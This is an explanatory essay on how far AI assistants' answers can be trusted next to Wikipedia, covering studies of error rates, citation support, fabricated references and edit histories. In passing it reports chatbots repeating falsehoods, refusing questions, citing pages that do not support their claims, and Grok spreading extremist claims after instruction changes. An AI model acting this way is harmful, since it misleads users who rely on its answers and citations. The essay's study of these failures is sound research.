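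If checking an answer takes 5 minutes and 7% of answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 70 minutes. If one in three answers is wrong, that figure drops to 15 minutes. Most people would consider losing their vote worse than wasting 70 minutes, so it makes sense to check a registration deadline on an official website, whichever chatbot supplied it.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, the connection programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results. Proof News reports in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that Meta raised the same objection to a 2024 test and called the analysis "meaningless". Proof News pointed out that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may get such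 answers without knowing where they come from.

### How the choice of questions moves the error rate

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then marked 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

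*News Integrity in AI Assistants* found at least one significant problem in 45% of assistants' answers to questions about the news. The most common kind was poor sourcing (31%), such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. That 20% is a better measure of how often an answer gets the facts badly wrong than the 45% that became the headline.

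The organizers took the questions from real searches and did not try to make them difficult, but the results varied greatly from question to question. The table shows the share of answers with significant problems other than sourcing.

| Worst results | | Best results | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's place of origin | 14% |
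| Reasons for the American bombing of Yemen | 46% | Reason two astronauts were stranded in orbit | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's avoidance of suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's interest in buying Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is easing | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

A test of only the six questions on the left would have produced a rate of about 44%, compared with about 15% for the six on the right, even though the assistants, journalists and weeks were the same. Each question had around 90 answers, so chance explains little of the gap.

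Some tests include hard questions on purpose. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, used 15 ordinary questions about voting and five about disputed claims for each of ten American states, in English and Spanish. If a model got 4% of the ordinary questions wrong and 40% of the others, its overall error rate would be 13%, more than three times the rate for a voter who only asks ordinary questions, such as when the polls close. Hard questions help find weaknesses quickly, but their results shouldn't be treated as an everyday error rate.

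### What counts as a wrong answer?

The 90% figure also concerns the midterms. The newsletter anchorchange, whose author is one of the experts involved, reports that the company Forum AI collected expert judgments on more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots and found nine in ten flawed. Factual errors counted as flaws, but so did a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer could give the right polling date and still be flawed. The 90% doesn't contradict the 14% from the voting-logistics test, because the two figures measure different things on different questions.

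Refusals to answer also complicate accuracy tests. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with questions about false claims in the news. The first two rows of this table come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and the third is the remainder.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
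| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Everything else | 51% | 65% |

After developers gave the chatbots access to the web and made them refuse less often, the rate of false answers nearly doubled. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. If the remaining answers were sound, the share of questions that got good answers rose too. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made the answers better for some questions and worse for others. Whether users were better off overall depends partly on where they would have gone after a refusal.

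A year later, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves users uninformed, which is a different problem from misinforming them.

### Compared with what?

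Nature counted errors in both Wikipedia and Britannica, but most tests of AI assistants don't compare them with another source. The EBU's journalists did not apply their criteria to news articles written by people, although the EBU acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make the same types of errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants may draw readers away from their websites.

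One test comes close to Nature's design. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had recently spread. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one like "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

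The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, roughly one in six, were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

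NPR's scoring was generous to the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link passed even though a user might have clicked on a bad one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made their average worse. Because the 300 results come from only 15 stories, the gap between 7% and 15% is less certain than it looks.

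AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft's Bing summaries failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many supposed failures offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair for estimating an everyday error rate, but it matters less for comparing the search engines, which faced the same questions.

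Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot called BallotBot for questions about ballot measures, while others used the traditional printed voter guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, the chatbot's users were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. The experiment measured what people knew afterwards, which matters more to a voter than the accuracy of the chatbot's sentences. But BallotBot covered only ballot measures, so the result may not hold for general-purpose assistants.

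Web search still turns up a wider range of claims than chatbots do. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) describes a comparison of 27 chatbots with web search on 155 topics. Search scored 3,110 on the researchers' measure of how many different claims it turned up, about 19% more than the best chatbot's 2,621. The gap had been narrowing for three years. A wider range is useful on a disputed subject, but some of the extra claims may be false.

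These comparisons suggest that by 2026 a good chatbot with web access was often a reasonable place to start. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that he now prefers to begin with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

### Testing something that keeps changing

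The experts who reviewed Wikipedia for Nature read the same text as any other visitor that day, and anyone can still find the old versions. Assistants have no shared text or public archive like this. Full Fact ran into this problem in another trial because it could not tell which model people were getting in their apps. It tested three versions of Gemini through Google's API, and Google replied that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims in question.

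The user's wording can change the answer too. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, and all five declined at first. After a few more prompts, which often mentioned that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists to users who presented themselves as liberal or conservative, but none gave one to users who presented themselves as independent. A tester who stopped after the first question would have recorded five refusals. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying such differences think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

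An assistant's answer also depends on its web search, which can turn up pages that are long out of date. In the EBU study, Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope about a month after his death, and Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. The tests may have been easier than normal use in one respect, because many broadcasters that usually block AI assistants from reading their articles lifted the blocks for the study.

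Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that none had covered. The same model can therefore look more or less reliable depending on how much people have already written about the subject.

Publishing a test also makes its questions less useful for later tests. After NPR shared failed questions with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Repeating those questions will turn up fewer failures, but it won't show whether answers to other questions improved. Testers need fresh questions each time, which makes it harder to compare one round with the next.

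Models also change faster than researchers can publish. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected their answers, but GPT-5 had replaced it as the default by the time their report appeared in October 2025. In a press release, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45%, although the answers behind it were by then 13 months old.

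### How an old figure misleads

Assistants have improved quickly. The BBC ran a smaller study in December 2024, about six months before the international one. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's tests fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to put down to chance. Significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve. But ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o both times, so its result doesn't show whether newer models are more accurate. The second round also had fewer questions about developing stories, which probably made it easier, but it used free versions of the assistants, while the first mostly used paid ones.

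Tests on election questions show a larger change over a longer period. In early 2024, workshop participants, including experts, rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate, PBS reported. By October 2026, another test rated 14% of answers about voting logistics as inaccurate. The two tests used different questions and judges, which could account for part of the difference, but few people who follow the field doubt that accuracy has improved.

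An error rate for an AI assistant therefore has to be reported with a date, the name of the model and the type of question. Someone who still assumes that half of all election answers are wrong would make a 5-minute check whenever a mistake might waste more than 10 minutes. At an error rate of 14%, the check is worthwhile only when a mistake might waste more than about 36 minutes. Someone who checks when a mistake might waste between 10 and 36 minutes is relying on the assistant too little, because they are using a test result that was accurate when it came out but is now out of date.

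Good results on old tests can also mislead, since the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits repeated more falsehoods in 2025 than in 2024. The types of question that assistants get wrong seem to change more slowly than their error rates. Full Fact in 2026 and the broadcasters in 2025 both found outdated facts presented as current, and the election tests found mistakes about local rules. Even without a current error rate, users can reasonably keep checking answers about things that changed recently or vary by place.

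Advice about where to start needs updating more often. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that a year earlier he would have said voters were better off with an internet search than with an AI tool. He was no longer so sure, because AI tools were becoming more accurate and few voters would spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office.

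## Do citations make a source checkable, and do readers check them?

An error rate helps a reader decide whether to check an answer, and a citation should make the check quick. Someone who doubts a town's founding year can open one page instead of searching for a source. But how much a citation helps depends on the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, asks separately whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do.

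### How verifiability became Wikipedia's central rule

Many early Wikipedia articles cited nothing. Editors drafted a verifiability policy in 2003, around the time they banned original research, meaning facts and theories nobody has published elsewhere. Wales later explained that the ban began as a practical way to deal with physics cranks. A volunteer without a physics degree can't refute a new theory of gravity, but can ask which journal published it.

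From 2005 the policy summed up the rule as "verifiability, not truth". The phrase meant that being true was not enough to get a statement into an article. A resident who knows when the town's mill burned down still needs a published source. Some editors took the phrase to mean that truth didn't matter, and defended statements they knew to be wrong because a newspaper had printed them. In 2012, after long arguments, editors removed the phrase from the policy's opening. The rule hardly changed, and editors can still leave out a sourced statement if they have good reason to think it is wrong.

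Any editor who doubts an unsourced statement can tag it, and readers then see the words "citation needed" in small raised type after the sentence. The tag records the month and adds the article to a public list that volunteers work through. Somebody may supply a source or delete the statement, but there is no deadline, and some tags stay for years. By 2023 more than half a million English Wikipedia articles had at least one. Even if nobody acts on it, the tag helps readers by marking the exact sentence to be wary of.

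Since 2018 editors have also kept a list of sources they often argue about. They discuss each source's record, such as whether it corrects its mistakes, and summarize the outcome in the list. The main ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should hardly ever use the source. Editors had already in effect deprecated the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, in 2017. Some ratings cover only part of a publication, so articles by Forbes magazine's staff count as reliable, while those by its outside contributors mostly don't. Wikipedia itself is rated generally unreliable, which rules out the most direct kind of circular sourcing. The ratings are editors' opinions. Sanger considers them politically one-sided, and in 2025 he called for an end to source blacklists.

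The rule lets readers trust a named source instead of an unknown author. A reader who doesn't know who wrote a sentence can believe it because Reuters reported it. But this works only if Reuters did report it, which a footnote doesn't prove.

### Do Wikipedia's sources support its claims?

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on articles about people. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, split each sentence into small claims. For each claim in the body of an article, it chose up to three sentences of evidence from the web pages cited there and scored how well they supported the claim, from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (full support). For claims in an article's opening section, the model looked for support in the body instead, because Wikipedia lets openings go without footnotes on the grounds that the body should repeat the same facts and cite them.

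About 30% of the claims in the body had no support in their accessible sources, and about 22% of the claims in the openings had no support in the body. A 2025 version of the study, covering 1,485 biographies and some 150,000 claims, found 27% and 20%.

These percentages depend on the model's judgment, so Walden and colleagues compared it with their own on 160 claims. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately well (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Whether a source supports a claim is often debatable, so the 30% is best read as a rough figure.

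An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false. Many of the unsupported claims in openings were dates and places of birth or death that the body didn't repeat. In the body, a claim may come from a printed book or a paywalled article that the researchers couldn't check. Editors may also put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences, or cite a page whose content later changes. In all these cases, the claim lacks support but isn't contradicted. The CLAIRE program, which looked for contradictions within Wikipedia, confirmed them for only 3.3% of facts.

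A smaller check by hand shows why it is hard to judge whether a source supports a sentence. In *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, a researcher describes reading the sources behind citations that people added in December 2025. One sentence said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four claims in it, and a source could easily confirm three and omit the year. Of the first 51 citations, all from people with fewer than ten edits, about 30% fully supported the sentence they were attached to, 25% partly supported it and 25% did not. The rest were in other languages, behind paywalls or no longer working.

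Most of the partly supported statements seemed likely to be true. Another volunteer found far fewer unsupported claims in a separate sample, and the researcher thought that result was probably more representative of Wikipedia as a whole. Beginners' citations are evidently worse than average, and experienced editors may later fix or remove them.

### Do readers open the references?

Readers hardly ever check Wikipedia's citations. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Desktop readers held the mouse over a footnote, which displays the reference, in 1.4% of views. Nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses cited in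 articles in those four weeks.

Readers clicked references more often in short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking its claims. They were especially likely to click references about births, deaths and marriages.

A low click rate doesn't mean that readers are careless. Most people who look up a film's release date would lose almost nothing if it were wrong, so under the rule for when to check they are right not to click. On Wikipedia, the few who do click can in principle protect everyone else, because all readers share one text. If one reader finds that a source doesn't support a sentence and removes the sentence, every later reader benefits. Although the click rate is only 0.29%, *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, puts the total at more than 14 million clicks in one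 month.

But those clicks are spread over many citations. Suppose an article has 50 references, 0.29% of views lead to a click on one of them, and one in ten readers who find an unsupported sentence fixes it. If the article gets a million views a month, somebody will fix a given bad citation after about five days on average. With 10,000 views a month, it takes about 17 months. Piccardi and colleagues found a higher click rate for short articles, 0.68%, but even at that rate, fixing a bad citation in an article with five references and 100 views a month would take about six years.

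The real delays are probably shorter, because the researchers excluded anyone who edited during the study, and editors do much of the checking. The rule requiring citations also helps before anyone opens a source. Editors twice deleted the invented Maurice Jarre quotation within hours, and they didn't have to read a source to do it because the quotation cited none. If Fitzgerald had cited a real but irrelevant obituary, someone would have had to read it.

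The few users who check an AI assistant's citations protect far fewer people than the few readers who check Wikipedia's. A user who finds that a link doesn't support an answer can ignore the answer or report it to the company, but can't correct the answer the next person will get. The company might improve the system after enough complaints. Otherwise each user has to rely on their own checks, so it matters more how often the sources support the answers.

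### Do an assistant's sources support its answers?

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions, asks a model to answer them with sources, splits the answers into statements and judges whether the sources support each one. Across seven models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something their sources did not fully support. Even for OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

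*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first version of a study published in April 2025, tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro, which were already old by the time of publication. Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Web search solved the problem of broken links for GPT-4, but nearly half of its answers still contained an unsupported statement. The program that judged whether sources supported the statements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

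GPT-4o's 30% matches the figure for Wikipedia's biographies. The two tests covered different subjects and used different definitions, so the match doesn't show that the citations are equally good. It does make it harder to argue that Wikipedia's footnotes support its text and an assistant's don't.

Newer models did not clearly do better on harder work. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with links. They gave the agents 130 questions that required several sources. A program then opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows some of the results.

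| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A glance at the linked page will therefore nearly always reassure a user, even though the page often lacks the cited fact. Newer versions were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors. Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures only whether the cited page supports the claim, so it would pass an error copied correctly from a web page and fail a true claim with the wrong link.

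More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its search tools, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. That fell to 46% with a limit of 10 and 17% with a limit of 150. Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Part of the drop could come from the scoring program, which applied each link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The researchers also reviewed only 50 to 100 of the program's judgments by hand. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

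Bad citations make checking slower. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to open a link and look for the claim, and 10 minutes to search for a source from scratch. If the link supports the claim 77% of the time, a check takes 2 minutes plus a 23% chance of another 10, or 4.3 minutes on average. The average rises to 7.2 minutes if the link supports the claim 48% of the time, and to 10.3 minutes at 17%, which is slower than ignoring the links and searching from scratch.

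### References to works that don't exist

Invented references attract the most attention, and they have reached scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works can't be found this way because of typing errors or obscure publishers, so the researchers measured how many titles were missing before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase since then as invented.

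By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The researchers estimate about 147,000 invented references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. Most were mixed in with real references, a few to a paper, which suggests that many authors accepted an assistant's suggestions without looking each one up.

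Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with untraceable references into journals, and estimate that 85% of the invented references got past reviewers and editors into the published versions. Journals have a strong tradition of citing sources, as well as editors and referees, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes somebody else has already checked.

Another audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and others, found far fewer invented references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 1 paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao's rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 would mean around 14 invented references per 100 papers, while Topaz's rate for that year is about one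 affected paper in 500.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the audits' methods. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the audits, notes that Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identification number, which invented works are less likely to have. Zhao's method would also count any other recent rise in cited works that are missing from the databases. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both audits found a steep increase.

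Software can catch many invented references. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks up each reference and classifies it as correct, slightly wrong or invented. It was right 89% of the time on a test set of physics references. But it doesn't check whether the cited work supports the claim, and citations that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones. Even on SSRN, fewer than 2 references in 100 appeared to be invented, while the pages the research agents cited often failed to support a quarter to a half of the agents' claims.

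### Real sources behind unsupported text

Wiki Education, the nonprofit that helps students write Wikipedia articles, expected to find invented sources when it looked into AI-written text. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes how staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reading the articles and their sources.

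Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant source for information it did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff did not review human-written articles the same way for comparison. If one unsupported sentence were enough to fail an article, and 30% of cited claims in ordinary biographies are unsupported, then an ordinary biography with ten cited claims would fail 97% of the time. The finding that nearly every sentence failed is much stronger evidence, because a far smaller share of sentences in human-written articles are unsupported.

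In March 2026 editors of the English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots, with exceptions for translation and light copyediting. Wiki Education's July follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that students whose work is flagged by the AI detector Pangram must now quote the passage that supports each claim before their text can return to Wikipedia. The same test is useful for any AI answer, since a citation is no help if the user can't find a supporting passage in it. Pangram flagged just over 10% of student work after Wiki Education began warning students, down from a peak in spring 2025.

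### What citations do to trust

Users of AI summaries seldom open the sources either. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 12,600 of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

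PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google objected to the method and called the sample of searches unrepresentative. Summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference in clicks. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. It is higher than the 0.29% for Wikipedia's references, though someone searching Google is more likely to be looking for a link to open. Wikipedia was among the three sites the summaries cited most, so some of those who clicked would have landed on an article with its own references to check.

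Citations seem to raise trust whether or not anybody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions in March 2024 and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, wrote all the answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some got links that a Google search had returned for the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

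People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The links were added after ChatGPT had finished writing, so they could not have made the answers more accurate. Preferring an answer with sources can still be reasonable, because in other settings a writer who gives sources may well be more careful, but an assistant can add links to a bad answer as easily as to a good one.

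Participants checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations, even though just holding the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations (7.6 against 7.7 on average). Checking may have lowered trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at its links. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not choose who checked.

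Making the evidence easier to see may not make readers rely less on an AI's answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that marked which claims in an AI answer had support in the source papers. The researchers trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text when they edited it. They were working under time pressure, and rewriting the text would have taken effort.

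### Answers that carry their own check

For some questions, a user can check the answer without trusting any source. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long, so no one could read it all, but it is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

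Readers can accept this result without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, but they do have to trust the checking program, which is small and has been examined by many people. Someone also has to confirm that the statement at the end of the proof is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. That still takes expertise, but far less than following 17 million lines. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check, whereas a footnote directs the reader to another source that could be wrong.

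Simpler answers can also be much easier to check than to find. If an assistant gives two factors of a large number, the user can multiply them. If it writes a program to sort lists, the user can run it on a few lists, though passing those tests doesn't prove that it will always work.

Most everyday questions can't be checked this way because their answers depend on facts about the world that the question doesn't contain. No calculation will show whether a museum opens on Mondays or whether a drug is safe for a particular patient. Someone has to look at the museum's timetable or study what happened to people who took the drug, and everyone else has to rely on their report. Everyday questions are also less precise than mathematical ones. A town's founding year might mean when the first settlers arrived or when it received its charter, so one reliable source could give 1824 and another 1842.

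## What does a public editing record give readers, and do AI assistants have one?

If one reliable source dates a town's founding to 1824 and another to 1842, the footnote in a Wikipedia article shows which source the editors used but not that they chose between two. To learn that, a reader has to open the article's history or talk page, where the editors may have explained why they preferred one date.

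### What a reader can look up

The English Wikipedia's article on abortion is an example of a contested page. For several years its opening sentence mentioned the death of the embryo or fetus, and later versions left that out.

Editors usually add a short explanation to each edit in the version history. To find out when the word "death" disappeared, a reader can open a version halfway down the list, check for the word, and keep halving the range that remains. Even with 10,000 versions this takes about 14 steps, and volunteers have written tools that do it automatically. The reader can then see who removed the word and whether anyone put it back. A sentence that has stood for years in this article has survived many hostile readers. Age is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a neglected article, since false claims about Seigenthaler stayed up for four months.

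On the talk page, editors argued over whether "death" was a plain medical fact or a loaded word. Neither version of the sentence contains a factual error, so both would probably pass an accuracy test, and readers can learn that the definition was a choice only from the discussion.

Editors can also put a banner at the top of an article, warning for instance that its neutrality is disputed or that it needs more citations. The banner carries a date and often links to the discussion behind it. An article without a banner may still have problems that nobody has noticed.

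A padlock icon means that administrators have restricted who can edit the page, as they have often done with the abortion article. Protection makes readers less likely to see a prank edit. It also suggests that people have fought over the page, but it doesn't show whether the more accurate version prevailed.

Finally, editors grade articles, from "stub" for the shortest up to "featured article". One reviewer can approve a "good article" after checking it against a list of criteria, while a featured article has to satisfy a group of reviewers. The grade describes the version the reviewers read, which may be thousands of edits old.

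### Does seeing the history change trust?

Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008) tested this in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?* using eight articles, including the abortion article. They paid 127 people to rate, on a 7-point scale, whether an article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. Each article came with a summary of its editing history, including how stable the text had been, how much of it anonymous users had written and who had edited it last. The researchers manipulated these summaries so that some people saw a reassuring one and others a worrying one beside the same text.

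The reassuring summary raised ratings and the worrying one lowered them, compared with a separate group who saw no summary. The effect was about the same for good articles as for weaker ones. The experiment therefore shows that information about an article's history can sway people, but not whether it helps them judge the article. To test that, researchers would have to show real histories and see whether trust rose for accurate articles and fell for inaccurate ones. Participants also had to answer questions about the summary, whereas ordinary readers might ignore it.

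Pirolli, Wollny and Suh (2009), in *So you know you're getting the best possible information*, tested WikiDashboard, a tool that displays the editing histories of Wikipedia articles and their authors. People who used it found both the articles and the authors more credible. This added trust is an improvement only if they had trusted those articles too little before.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built WikiTrust so that readers wouldn't have to interpret a page's edit history themselves. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes the reputation score it relied on. Authors gained reputation when later editors kept their changes, and lost it when someone soon undid them. WikiTrust coloured the background of each word, from orange for text with little support to white for text that reputable authors had written or left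 in place.

eWeek's *Wikipedia Multicolor Reliability Tracker Offers Trusted Text* (2009) reported that Wikipedia planned to offer the colouring as an option, but it never became a standard part of the site. It also measured whether text survived, which is different from whether it was true. If the editor who fixed only the spelling in Seigenthaler's biography had a good reputation, WikiTrust would have counted that edit in favour of the false claims.

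### People who check on readers' behalf

Few readers probably look at this record. Only 0.29% of page views lead to a click on a reference, and studying an article's history takes longer. But a public record can help readers who never open it, because other people check it for them. McHenry used old versions to show that the Hamilton article had gotten worse. Researchers can download Wikipedia's current text or its whole history without asking permission, and anyone who doubts their findings can repeat the work.

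Readers still depend on which pages the auditors choose to examine, and auditors tend to choose popular or embarrassing ones. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that second-tier articles don't consistently get close attention from editors. Outsiders probably give those articles even less attention.

### What AI companies disclose

An AI assistant's answer has no history page. Users can save or share their own conversations, but nobody outside the company can see how the assistant answered the same question for other people last month. Companies publish other kinds of information, which the table compares with Wikipedia's edit history.

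| | What it discloses | What it covers | Who can change or contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's version history | Nearly every change and who made it | One article | Any reader can revise the text, and other editors can revert the revision |
| Published rules for a model | How the company wants it to behave | All its answers | The company decides; outsiders can comment |
| System card | Safety measures and test results | One model | The company writes it; outsiders can publish their own tests |
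| Release notes | Changes that the company chose to announce | One update | The company |
| Displayed reasoning | Text the model produced before answering, or a summary of it | One answer | The user can object, but only in that conversation |

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. These documents can help a user tell whether an odd refusal was deliberate, but they can't show whether a date in an answer is right. Willrich (2026) reports in *The Week That Was* that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed research on how to open such constitutions to public oversight and discussion.

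Elon Musk's company xAI has come closer to a version history. In May 2025 its assistant, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions, then posted those instructions on a public site that records revisions. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the company deleted that line afterward. But training also shapes Grok's answers, and users can't inspect it in the same way. They also have to take the company's word that the posted text is what Grok receives.

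A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards, monitoring and tests by outside organizations, and assesses whether people could use the model to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This information about the model is important, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know when a town was founded.

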